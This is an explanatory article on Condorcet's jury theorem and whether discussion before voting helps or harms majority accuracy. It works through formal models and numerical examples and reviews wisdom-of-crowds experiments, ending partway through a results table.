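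For example, suppose that three of five leaders are right and each voter always copies whoever they consult. If voters consult only the leaders, each is right 60 per cent of the time and their votes are independent. A majority of nine voters is then right with probability 0.733, and a majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right. If voters also consult each other, every pair of votes has a correlation of one sixth. A majority of nine is then right with probability 0.657, and the majority's accuracy never exceeds 0.6875, however many people vote. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time, so the entire loss comes from correlation.

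When voters sometimes adopt the opposite opinion, talk lowers their competence as well. With the same leaders and a q of 0.9, a voter who consults only leaders is right 58 per cent of the time. If voters also consult each other, this falls to 54.1 per cent in a group of 25 and 50.2 per cent in a group of 1,001. In very large groups, the majority does no better than a coin toss.

This collapse depends on the number of leaders staying fixed while the electorate grows. With 1,001 voters, only five of the 1,005 people a voter might consult are leaders. The paper's formulas imply that if the number of leaders grew in proportion to the electorate, competence would stay above one half, correlation would tend to zero and the probability that the majority is right would again approach one.

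Braha and de Aguiar also simulated 501 voters with about eight connections each. Networks with a few highly connected voters produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than random networks did. Voters arranged in a ring, who consulted only those nearest to them, had weaker correlations and more accurate majorities, and so did voters in rings with a few long-distance links. These results fit Rousseau's preference for many small associations over one large one. In all four kinds of network, however, the majority was less accurate than it would have been if voters had consulted only the leaders.

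The main objection to these models is that the people in them pass on opinions without giving their reasons. Braha and de Aguiar acknowledge that their model leaves out the exchange of reasons and evidence. Because their voters know nothing to begin with, they have nothing to teach each other, so the theorem cannot show that the harm from discussion outweighs what people learn from it. Hahn and colleagues' agents do learn from one another, but they hear only that a proposition is true or false. A juror who hears that the witness was not wearing her glasses can judge how much that matters, instead of just following or ignoring another juror's opinion of "guilty". Sharing evidence can still lead to double counting, though. According to Braha and de Aguiar, a 2025 model by Dietrich and Spiekermann shows that deliberation can lower a majority's competence if people give too much weight to evidence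 that many of them already share.

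## The case for discussing first

A vote records people's answers but not their reasons. One juror may know when a crime took place, and another may know where the defendant was at that hour. Neither fact alone clears the defendant, so both jurors may vote to convict if they don't first share what they know. Those who favour discussion worry less about lost independence than about evidence that goes unused in a silent vote.

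In *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* (2024, printed in the journal in 2025), Dietrich and Spiekermann model this argument mathematically. Braha and de Aguiar cite the model as a warning, but Dietrich and Spiekermann mostly favour discussion.

### Sources, sharing and absorbing

The two options in the model are 1 and −1, and each is equally likely to be correct. Each source, such as a witness report, a statistic or an argument, has a reading that is positive if the source supports option 1 and negative if it supports option −1. The further the reading is from zero, the stronger the support. Readings are independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean is the correct option and whose standard deviation is σ. If σ is 2, a source supports the correct option with probability Φ(1/2), or about 0.691.

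Each voter has a set of sources, which may overlap with other voters' sets. Voters add up the readings from their sources and choose the option that the total favours, and those with no sources abstain. Adding is the correct way to combine independent readings because a reading of e multiplies the odds in favour of option 1 by exp(2e/σ²), so the combined effect of several readings depends only on their sum.

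In the first step of discussion, each voter shares each of her sources with some probability. In the second, each voter who lacks a shared source absorbs it with some probability. Sharing can fail because an impression is hard to put into words, and absorbing can fail because an argument is hard to follow. Nobody forgets a source. Voters also recognise a source they already have, so someone who hears the same testimony from three people counts it once, which the panel misled by the two clerks could not do.

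### What a silent vote wastes

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe three failures of voting without discussion. One is that evidence shared by many voters is counted too many times. Suppose that three of five voters heard the same witness, whose testimony has a reading of −1, while the other two each have a different source with a reading of 1. If option 1 is correct, two of the three sources support it, but the group votes against it three to two because the witness's testimony decides three votes and each of the other sources decides only one.

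A silent vote also gives no extra weight to people who know more. If one voter's readings add up to 5 and two other voters' readings add up to −1 each, the two outvote the one, even though the combined evidence favours the one voter's side by 3.

The remaining failure occurs when evidence is informative only in combination. Dietrich and Spiekermann adapt an example from Barelli and colleagues, in which a group wants to accept a political candidate only if she is a centrist, and each member has one rough impression of her position. If one member places her far to the left and another far to the right, both vote to reject her, but the average of their impressions puts her near the centre. Such evidence is complementary, meaning that the support it gives as a whole differs from the sum of the support each piece gives alone.

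Complementary evidence cannot occur when readings are independent given the correct option, so Dietrich and Spiekermann analyse it in a more general version of the model. They prove that discussion never creates new cases of this failure if nobody loses a source and the discussion reveals no new source. The proof is about who has access to which combinations of evidence, and does not establish that the majority becomes more accurate.

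### The ceiling on accuracy

A group can do no better than someone who has every source and adds up all the readings. If option 1 is correct and there are |S| sources, the total has a mean of |S| and a standard deviation of σ√|S|. It is therefore positive with probability

Φ(√|S|/σ)

For five sources and a σ of 2, this ceiling is about 0.868. Extra voters cannot raise it, because they draw on the same five sources. With 20 sources, it would be 0.987. However many people vote, the majority will be wrong whenever the evidence as a whole is misleading, as with the jurors who all heard one witness.

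Dietrich and Spiekermann prove one theorem for voting without discussion and another for voting after it. Without discussion, majority accuracy never exceeds the ceiling, and it is strictly lower if there is some source that no voter is certain to have. As the group grows, accuracy tends to the ceiling if each voter's probability of having each source exceeds 2^(−1/|S|) by some fixed margin. This condition makes each voter more likely than not to have all the sources. By the law of large numbers, most members of a large group then have all of them, and those members vote for the option that the total evidence supports.

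The condition is very demanding. With five sources, each voter must have each source with probability above 0.87.

Discussion leaves the ceiling unchanged but weakens the condition for approaching it. If a is the probability that a voter has a source at the start and b the probability of absorbing it during discussion once somebody shares it, the probability that the voter ends up without it is (1 − a)(1 − b). This product must be below 1 − 2^(−1/|S|) by a fixed margin, which for five sources means below about 0.129. The theorem also requires that the chance of a new member both having and sharing a given source does not shrink to zero as the group grows, so that in a large group somebody almost certainly shares each source.

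In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, each voter has a 0.2 probability of starting with any given one of five sources and a 0.85 probability of absorbing a source that others share. Before discussion, a voter has all five with probability 0.0003. After discussion in a large group, the probability is 0.88 for any given source and 0.53 for all five, so most voters are fully informed.

Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a silent group that fails the first one may still come fairly close to the ceiling. Suppose every member of a very large group has exactly one of the five sources, chosen at random. About a fifth of the votes then follow each source, and the majority goes whichever way at least three of the sources point. The majority is right with probability 0.825, which is 0.043 below the ceiling because the vote counts which way each source points but ignores how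 strongly.

A group can fall short of the ceiling for two reasons. Some sources may be unknown to all its members, which only new members can remedy unless the discussion itself uncovers new arguments. The group may also make poor use of sources that some members have, and discussion can reduce this problem. When discussion succeeds completely, the voters all have the same evidence and vote the same way. Their votes are then as dependent as possible, but no voting rule could get more out of their evidence.

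### How discussion can spoil a correct vote

Partial sharing is riskier. Suppose that option 1 is correct and five jurors each have one source, with readings of 2, 1, 1, 2 and −3. If they vote without discussion, they get the answer right by four to one. If only the fifth juror speaks and the others add his reading to their own, the jurors' totals become −1, −2, −2, −1 and −3, and they are unanimously wrong. If all five spoke, each juror would have a total of 3, and they would be unanimously right. When only the fifth juror speaks, his misleading source affects all five votes, while each of the other sources still affects only one.

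In their 2022 preprint, also titled *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Dietrich and Spiekermann identified five types of discussion that lower majority accuracy. They left the last of these out of the published version:

- **Private evidence.** Voters start with little or no evidence in common, so each source has about the same influence on a silent vote. Partial sharing upsets this balance.
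- **Little sharing, much absorbing.** Few sources come up, and nearly everyone takes them in.
- **Uneven sharing.** Some evidence is much easier to pass on than the rest. A statistic may reach everyone, for instance, while nobody manages to describe a witness's manner.
- **Uneven absorbing.** Voters share all kinds of evidence, but only some of it is easy to take in.
- **Unequal sharing.** One member shares everything and the others share nothing, so that member's sources spread to the whole group.

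Sharing only a little leads to overcounting. Suppose there are nine voters and five sources, and each voter has each source with probability 0.2 and shares each one they have with probability 0.1. A given source then comes up in discussion with probability 0.17. About 40 per cent of discussions bring up no source, and another 40 per cent bring up exactly one, which will influence nearly every vote if listeners absorb well. If voters instead share with probability 0.5, an average of three sources come up, and a single misleading one is less likely to dominate.

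All five types cause harm by making some sources much more widespread than others. Dietrich and Spiekermann measure this with an index of spread imbalance. For each pair of sources, they divide the difference in the number of voters who have them by the average of the two numbers, then take the mean over all pairs. The index rose in each example of harmful discussion that they simulated. They also measured how unequal voters' total evidence was. Discussion rarely increased this inequality, and when it did, accuracy fell only if spread imbalance had risen too. In all the harmful cases, voters also start with few sources on average. If they started with many, one more shared source could not easily dominate.

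### Condorcet's own setting

If each voter has exactly one source, which nobody else has, voters are equally competent and their votes are independent, as Condorcet assumed. For nine such voters and a σ of 2, each voter's competence is 0.691, and a majority vote without discussion is right with probability 0.890. The table shows what happens if some of the nine sources come up in discussion and everyone absorbs them.

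| Sources shared | Majority accuracy | Spread imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.797 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.826 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.846 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.907 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.921 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.933 | 0 |

A single shared source raises the competence of the eight listeners from 0.691 to 0.760, but it lowers majority accuracy by nine percentage points. The group has to share seven of its nine sources before discussion clearly improves majority accuracy. If it shares all nine, every voter's competence reaches 0.933, which is above the break-even level of 0.890 for a group whose members all vote the same way.

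The table also shows that spread imbalance is only a rough guide to harm. Sharing one source and sharing eight produce the same imbalance, but accuracy is 0.797 with one and 0.921 with eight, because voters who have absorbed eight sources know far more.

Dietrich and Spiekermann simulated this setting with a sharing probability of one half and found that discussion lowered majority accuracy, to about 0.858 when listeners absorbed everything they heard. They do not consider this a serious objection to discussion. In their view, the classical theorem tacitly makes the artificial assumption that people have entirely separate evidence, and so "the cards have been stacked against deliberation".

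They have a point, since jurors at the same trial share most of their evidence. But the private-source setting also differs from their theorems in that every new voter brings a new source, so a group can recruit more people instead of talking. Fifteen silent voters are right with probability 0.942, better than nine who share everything, while 13 fall just short at 0.928. When only five sources exist, no number of silent voters can match a group that has pooled all five. The choice between discussing and recruiting therefore depends heavily on whether additional voters know anything new.

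### When only dissenters speak

In the share-and-absorb model, the probability of sharing a source doesn't depend on what the others think. In the model from *Deliberation and epistemic democracy* (Ding and Pivato, 2021), it does. Explaining evidence takes time and effort, so members do it only when they disagree with the current majority, and they disclose only evidence that supports their own view. All pieces of evidence are equally strong. Everyone sees the others' opinions but not the evidence behind them. Members update their opinions after each disclosure, and the discussion ends when nobody is willing or able to disclose more.

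Suppose one juror has three pieces of evidence for guilt, two others have one piece each for innocence, and a fourth has none. A silent vote favours innocence by two to one, with one abstention, although the evidence favours guilt by three to two. If the jurors talk first, the first juror disagrees with the majority and discloses a piece of evidence. This persuades the fourth juror and leaves the other two undecided, so the majority now favours guilt. One of the undecided jurors responds with her evidence for innocence, which produces a tie. Whoever speaks next, the discussion ends with two pieces disclosed on each side. Three jurors are then undecided, but the first still has an undisclosed piece and casts the deciding vote for guilt, so the jury reaches the verdict that the full evidence supports without hearing all of it.

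Ding and Pivato prove that this always happens when dissenters speak one at a time, provided that three conditions hold. No two members can start with the same private evidence. At least one member must be neutral, starting with evenly balanced evidence or none. Any evidence that is public from the start must also be balanced, or at least one member must disagree with the side it favours.

If all dissenters speak at once, the same result has been proved only for groups with at most four members who are not neutral, and only when the initial public evidence is balanced and members whose undisclosed evidence is balanced stay silent. A larger group can settle on a verdict that its total evidence opposes. Suppose that four jurors have two pieces of evidence each for guilt, three have one piece each for innocence, and an eighth has none. Without discussion, they would vote four to three for guilt.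 If the three dissenters disclose their evidence together, each of the four knows two pieces for guilt and three for innocence, and switches sides. All eight jurors now favour innocence, so nobody has any reason to speak, and the eight pieces of evidence for guilt remain undisclosed.

### What the argument assumes

Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorems about accuracy assume that people are as willing to share evidence against their side as evidence for it. They describe how to extend the model to biased sharing but do not simulate it. The bias could matter a great deal. Suppose that nine jurors each have a private source with a σ of 2, the defendant is innocent, and the jurors share only incriminating evidence, which they all take at face value. On average, the shared readings add up to about 3.6 in favour of conviction, while a juror's own source averages only 1 in favour of acquittal. Listeners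 who knew about the bias could allow for the evidence being held back, but voters in this model just add up what they hear. Dietrich and Spiekermann also cite game-theory research which found that people may have reasons to manipulate a discussion even if they all want the correct outcome.

Voters must also combine evidence correctly. Adding up readings is right only if the sources are independent given the correct answer. If two equally reliable sources have a correlation of ρ, each should get only 1/(1 + ρ) times the weight of an independent source. Two witnesses with a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they talked to each other before the trial, should each count as two thirds of an independent witness. Jurors who give them full weight will overcount their testimony even if every source reaches every juror. In the more general version of the model, voters can weight evidence this way,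 but people who do not know where a report came from cannot work out the weights.

The recommendation to discuss before voting rests on simulations of a million rounds per setting, nearly all with nine voters, five sources and a σ of 2. Dietrich and Spiekermann report finding no further types of harm in unpublished checks with other values. From these results they conjecture that discussion improves majority accuracy if it is even and participatory, given any plausible initial distribution of sources. Discussion is even, or "neutral" in the published version, if a given person is as likely to share or absorb one source as another. It is participatory if everyone shares a substantial part of what they know. Some members may still share or absorb more than others.

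They allow for exceptions where the initial distribution of evidence is highly artificial. If all voters have exactly the same sources, discussion changes nothing. Copies of one language model come close to this when they answer the same prompt, unless someone gives them different evidence. Discussion can also do harm if a few voters have all the available evidence and the rest have none. Without discussion, the uninformed voters abstain and the informed ones decide. After an incomplete discussion, the previously uninformed voters may know just enough to vote and outnumber those who know more.

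The conjecture also leaves open how much sharing is enough. Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest an average sharing probability above 0.5 as one possible threshold. In Condorcet's setting with nine voters who absorb everything they hear, a sharing probability of 0.6 gives a majority accuracy of 0.875, below the 0.890 of a silent vote. Discussion matches the silent vote only when the sharing probability reaches about 0.7. Researchers can test whether real groups share that much of what only one member knows by splitting information among the members.

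## The case that voters were never independent

Jurors who sit through the same trial are not independent even before they talk. In the earlier example, a single shared witness gave a silent panel a correlation of one sixth. On a third view of deliberation, it is therefore misleading to say that discussion destroys independence, because the voters never had it. What matters on this view is how often the things they share lead them to the truth.

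### Jurors who all see the same evidence

In Condorcet's model, each additional juror in effect brings a new, independent piece of evidence about the defendant's guilt. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that real jurors all review the same evidence, however many there are, and that the law usually forbids them to use anything else. In their model, the defendant's guilt or innocence affects the evidence, which affects the votes. They count the defendant's manner in court and the jury's deliberation as evidence.

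A majority can go wrong in this model because the evidence is misleading, so that even an ideal observer who interpreted it perfectly would choose the wrong verdict. For example, the wind may blow an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Individual jurors can also misread the evidence and vote differently from the ideal observer. Let q be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and s the probability that a juror votes as the ideal observer would. Given the evidence, jurors misread it independently of one another. If Sₙ is Condorcet's formula with s in place of p, then

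Majority accuracy = q Sₙ + (1 − q)(1 − Sₙ)

The last term covers juries that misread misleading evidence and so reach the right verdict by accident. This version of the model is simpler than Dietrich and List's, which also lets q differ between guilty and innocent defendants and s vary with the evidence.

Suppose the evidence is misleading in 10 per cent of trials and each juror matches the ideal observer 70 per cent of the time. A single juror is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.66. The table compares these juries with juries of equally competent independent voters.

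| Jurors | Shared evidence | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.770 | 0.780 |
| 9 | 0.821 | 0.845 |
| 25 | 0.886 | 0.952 |
| Unlimited | 0.900 | 1 |

Dietrich and List prove that if jurors are better than chance at interpreting any evidence they might see, the probability that the majority matches the ideal observer approaches 1 as the jury grows. Majority accuracy therefore approaches q.

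A guilty verdict is also weaker evidence of guilt in this model. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and that all twelve jurors vote to convict. If the jurors were independent, with a competence of 0.66, the odds of guilt would be about 2,900 to 1. With the shared evidence, the odds are just under 9 to 1, because the evidence points the wrong way in one trial out of ten. If a conviction requires a probability of guilt above 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, no jury can justify one, however large it is. In a large jury, even unanimity adds almost nothing, because a 70 to 30 vote for guilt already makes it nearly certain which way the evidence points and so also gives odds of about 9 to 1.

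The argument for voting before talking still applies despite the ceiling, because jurors misread the evidence independently and a majority vote cancels many of those errors. If discussion made nine jurors vote as one, it would have to raise s from 0.7 to 0.901 to make up for the lost independence, the same break-even level as in Condorcet's setting. But if discussion taught these jurors nothing, voting as one would lower their accuracy by 16 percentage points, compared with 20 if the evidence were never misleading.

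### Treating common causes as given

In 1956 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two things are correlated but neither influences the other, they must have a common cause, and that the correlation disappears once one conditions on all their common causes, that is, holds them fixed. For instance, the votes of the jurors who shared a witness are correlated across all trials, but independent within the set of trials where the witness is reliable and within the set where the witness is misleading.

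Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, apply this idea to a government that asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. Even if the economists never communicate, they rely on the same bank balance sheets and theories. Dietrich and Spiekermann define the decision problem as the correct answer together with all the common causes of the votes. It excludes factors that affect only one economist, such as an argument at home. Given the problem, the economists' votes are independent.

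But Franz Dietrich had already argued, in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (2008), that conditioning on the problem makes it impossible to know whether the voters are competent. An observer may see that the evidence strongly suggests guilt and so expect most jurors to convict. Whether that makes the jurors very competent or very incompetent depends on whether the defendant is guilty, which is what the jury is supposed to find out.

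One could instead condition only on whether the defendant is guilty and assess jurors over a whole class of trials. Competence then becomes plausible, because misleading cases should be a minority in any natural class. Dietrich adds that people who noticed they were usually wrong could improve by reversing their judgments. But independence now fails, because the class includes trials in which the same misleading evidence affects every juror.

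According to Dietrich, this dilemma explains much of the dispute over whether discussion undermines independence. In 1989 the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that being persuaded by someone's argument is different from copying that person's vote. He is right if one treats the discussion as a fixed part of the problem, but his opponents are right if one considers many cases together, because a discussion that goes badly can mislead everyone who took part.

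### Large groups are fallible but better

Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid the dilemma with a weaker assumption about competence. Their competence-sensitive jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, assumes that votes are independent given the problem and that all voters are equally competent on any one problem. This shared competence may be below one half on some problems, but it must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as a competence of 0.4. Under these conditions, majority accuracy never falls as the group grows from one odd size to the next. Its limit, as for large groups with a common cause, is the probability that competence exceeds one half plus half the probability that it is exactly one half.

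The formula for the gain from two extra voters, C(n, m) [p(1 − p)]ᵐ (2p − 1), shows why accuracy cannot fall. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for competences of 0.6 and 0.4, while 2p − 1 is 0.2 at 0.6 and −0.2 at 0.4. Two extra voters therefore add exactly as much accuracy on a problem of competence 0.6 as they remove on a problem of competence 0.4. If the easier problems are at least as common as the harder ones, the group cannot lose accuracy overall.

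Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate their assumption with this distribution:

| Competence on the problem | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of problems | 10 | 20 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Adding voters helps, but not very much. A single voter is right 57 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote is right 58.7 per cent of the time with three voters, 60.8 per cent with nine and 62.7 per cent with 25, and its accuracy approaches 65 per cent as the group grows without limit.

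The assumption about competence is stricter than it may look. It fails for the earlier mix of easier and misleading questions, where extra voters eventually lowered accuracy, because competence there was often 0.3 and never 0.7. Dietrich and Spiekermann regard distributions with such gaps as artificial, but a smooth distribution can also violate the assumption, for instance if voters find most problems very easy and a fair number slightly misleading.

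The jury theorem can be applied without listing the common causes. Suppose an observer cannot tell voters apart, and so considers any three of them as likely to be the ones who are right as any other three. If this holds for groups of every size, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that the votes are independent given the share of correct votes in an unlimited group. Dietrich and Spiekermann use that share in place of competence, which generalises a theorem Ladha published in 1993.

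### Judging discussion by its effect on competence

On this account, discussion is one of the circumstances that make up the problem, so it does not threaten voters' independence given the problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that we can focus on how discussion changes the distribution of competence. Discussion helps if it turns difficult problems into easier ones.

How much discussion helps depends on the size of the group. Suppose that in the distribution above, discussion raises competence to 0.6 on half of the problems where it was 0.4. The average voter gains two percentage points, a group of nine gains 4.7 and a group of unlimited size gains ten. If discussion instead raises competence to 0.8 wherever it was 0.6, the average voter gains seven points and a group of nine gains 8.6, but a group of unlimited size gains nothing, because it was already right on those problems. In a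 very large electorate, discussion affects accuracy only on problems where it moves competence to or across one half.

The trade-off between competence and independence remains, however. Suppose that nine voters have entirely separate evidence and a competence of 0.6 on every problem. After discussion they always agree, and they are right 70 per cent of the time. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's terms, competence is now 1 on 70 per cent of problems and 0 on the rest. Average competence has risen from 0.6 to 0.7, but majority accuracy has fallen from 0.733 to 0.7. This doesn't contradict their conclusion, which requires the whole distribution of competence to shift upwards. But to judge the effect of discussion, one has to know on which problems it makes people worse, as well as how it changes their average competence.

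### Can voters follow a leader and stay independent?

In Boland, Proschan and Tong's model, following an opinion leader always correlates votes. David Estlund argued in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994) that such shared influences do not automatically rule out independence. He claimed that under certain conditions, deferring to a leader can make voters more competent without violating independence, and so make the group more accurate.

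An invented example shows that this is possible. A leader is right 80 per cent of the time. Each voter's private judgment is right with probability 0.6 when the leader is right and 0.85 when the leader is wrong, perhaps because the leader understands technical cases but misjudges everyday ones. Once we know whether the leader is right, the voters' private judgments are independent of each other. If the voters ignore the leader, each has a competence of 0.65 and a majority of nine is right with probability 0.786. If each independently follows the leader 20 per cent of the time, their competence is 0.68 whether the leader is right or wrong. Their votes are then independent, and a majority of nine is right with probability 0.875.

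The example works because the voters' own judgment improves by exactly enough to offset the leader's mistakes. In Boland and colleagues' model, private judgment is equally good in both cases, so nothing offsets those mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann, discussing a similar claim in a later book by Estlund, accept that influences can cancel out but consider it extremely rare. Exact cancellation is probably rare, but a group can benefit without it. If the voters in the example followed the leader 30 per cent of the time, the correlation between their votes would be only about 0.01.

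A more serious problem is that sensible voters defer most to the best leaders. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues that Condorcet's theorem can fail precisely when the leader is reliable. Suppose nine voters each have independent evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time, and a leader has separate evidence. If the leader is right 55 per cent of the time, voters who weigh the evidence correctly follow their own whenever the two conflict, and the majority is right 73.3 per cent of the time. If the leader is right 65 per cent of the time, each voter does better by following the leader. Each voter's competence then rises to 65 per cent, but the majority's accuracy falls to 65 per cent.

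### When votes influence each other

Conditioning on common causes makes votes independent only if the votes do not influence each other. Suppose five jurors each have a competence of 0.6 on a particular problem and vote aloud, and the last four repeat whatever the first one says. Their votes are perfectly correlated even given the evidence and everything said beforehand, so the jury is no more accurate than its first juror.

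*Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2011), a talk based partly on the 2010 paper, adds the condition that the correct answer must not depend on the voters' opinions, or on anything that influences only one of them. A forecast that causes a bank run violates this condition. An intelligence agency can also violate it if each officer watches a different suspect to find out whether a secret meeting will take place. Suppose there are three suspects, the meeting takes place only if at least two attend, and each officer goes by her own suspect. Once you know that the meeting took place, you can infer from one officer's mistake that the other two were right. Here the dependence helps, since the majority is always right.

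A secret ballot after a discussion satisfies the condition that votes must not influence each other, but the theorem still does not show that a large group that talks will do better than a small one. It assumes that competence on each problem stays the same as the group grows. Dietrich acknowledges that his analysis makes this simplification, although discussion may depend on the size of the group. In a jury of 25, each member has less time to speak than in a jury of five, and a confident speaker can mislead more people at once.

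## What experiments with people show

Whether discussion teaches people enough to make up for their lost independence depends on how they influence one another, so no theorem can settle it. Psychologists have run many experiments on this, but not all bear directly on voting. In some, participants estimate a number, such as the length of a border, and researchers average the answers, whereas the jury theorem concerns a choice between fixed options. The experiments also differ in whether participants can argue or only see each other's answers.

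### Seeing other people's estimates

When a group estimates a number, guesses that are too high can offset guesses that are too low. The diversity prediction theorem states how much this helps. If xᵢ is person i's estimate, x̄ the group's average and θ the true value, then

(x̄ − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their estimates, measured as variance. If the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150, their average squared error is about 967 and the variance is about 867. Their average guess is 110, which has a squared error of 100.

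In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens to the wisdom of crowds when people see each other's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about geography and crime statistics. The students answered each question five times, without talking to each other, and earned money for accuracy. On two questions they saw the group's average after each round, on two they saw everyone's estimates, and on two they saw neither.

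A few very high guesses distorted the ordinary average. Switzerland recorded 198 murders in 2006, but the students' first estimates averaged 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high values. It came to 174.

Seeing others' estimates greatly reduced the groups' diversity and made students more confident, but it did not significantly reduce the groups' collective error. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the range of estimates. The researchers measured this by counting the estimates on each side of the truth and taking the smaller number, which is at most six in a group of 12. That number was about one lower when students saw others' estimates.

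Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that individual estimates had improved. In their *Reply to Farrell* (2011), Rauhut, Lorenz and their co-authors accepted this but pointed out that it follows from the diversity prediction theorem, by which average individual error must fall as much as diversity does if collective error stays the same. The two sides therefore disagree more about what to measure than about the data. The exchange helps someone who consults a single member but is of almost no benefit to someone who combines all 12 estimates.

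Collective error fell slightly, especially when students saw the group's average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the skew in the estimates. The ordinary average was usually too high and the geometric mean slightly too low, so students who moved towards the average pulled the geometric mean up towards the truth.

### Who influences whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, ran a larger experiment with a different result. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some were placed in networks of 40, where they saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to and revised their own estimate twice. Some networks were decentralised, with the same number of connections for everyone, and others were centralised, with far more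 connections for one randomly chosen person than for the rest. A control group revised their estimates twice without seeing anyone else's.

Becker (2018) reports the detailed results of this experiment in a dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. In the 13 decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43 per cent and average individual error by 23 per cent. The error of the group's average fell by 10 per cent, from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations, and the error of its median fell by 12 per cent. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3 per cent and neither the average nor the median improved significantly, so a second look at the question does not explain the gain.

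The group averages improved because people with larger initial errors revised their estimates more. The correlation between initial error and size of revision was 0.41, and still 0.25 after Becker controlled for how far each person's initial estimate was from the neighbours' average. Because more accurate people revised less, they had more influence on the final average, even though nobody knew who they were.

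In the 13 centralised networks, the group followed the central person. The error of the group's average fell by 43 per cent when that person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it pulled the group away. Overall, the group's average did not reliably improve. This fits the averaging model in which a chair whom everyone listens to has the most influence on the group's opinion.

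Becker uses simulations based on data from the Zurich experiment to argue that it was too small to detect an improvement like the one in decentralised networks. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed, so a network that helps with one question may do harm with another.

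### Many small discussions

People in these experiments could not explain their estimates to one another, but participants in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) could. At a live event, 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. They then formed groups of five, discussed each question for one minute and tried to agree on an answer. The researchers compared the average of the groups' answers with the average of the individual answers given beforehand.

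The main comparison used 280 groups, or 1,400 people, because the data from many other groups were incomplete. The average of the group answers was 49.2 per cent more accurate than the average of the individual answers. Stafford reports in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* that averaging the answers of just four groups, or 20 people, gave a better estimate than averaging the answers of all 1,400 people. Even a very short discussion therefore improved the estimate far more than adding participants did.

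Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes later experiments that suggest one reason discussion can improve estimates. Researchers told some groups to use Fermi estimation, which means splitting a hard quantity into parts that are easier to guess. These groups' errors were smaller than other groups' by 0.26 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Averaging the answers of people who used the method alone did not produce the same improvement, so the groups seem to have found better ways to break the problem down or better guesses for the parts.

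The design also kept the groups independent of each other, since no group heard what another had said. The same arrangement would make discussion less risky before a majority vote. If nine voters of competence 0.6 vote independently, without talking, their majority is right with probability 0.733. If all nine talk together and end up voting as one, discussion has to raise their competence to 0.733 to match that. If they instead talk in three separate groups of three, and each group then casts one vote, a competence of 0.661 is enough. Navajas and colleagues did not test such a vote, and their experiment does not show what would have happened if the whole crowd had talked together.

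### When someone can prove the answer

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested discussion in large groups. At a science festival in 11 French towns, they gave 1,958 people in 33 groups one problem each. The groups had about 20 to 210 people. Participants first worked in silence for about five minutes, then discussed the problem with the people sitting around them, and wrote an answer every minute.

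Two of the problems were demonstrative, meaning that anyone who finds the answer can prove it to the others using knowledge they all have. In one, a baguette and a sweet cost €1.10 together, and the baguette costs €1 more than the sweet. The sweet costs 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the baguette would cost €1.10 and the total would be €1.20. In the other problem, Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at John, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Many people say that it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

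Two further problems were factual and called for a number. A third pair asked about fair compensation and had no correct answer.

| Problem | Individual answers, before and after discussion | Effect on the group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and Linda | 12% correct, then 84% | Correct majority in no group before, in every group after |
| Baguette and sweet | 41% correct, then 91% | Correct majority in two groups before, in every group after |
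| Lifts in the Empire State Building | Average error 55, then 48 | Average more accurate in all six groups |
| Goals in the 2010 World Cup | Average error 96, then 52 | Average more accurate in two groups, less accurate in two |

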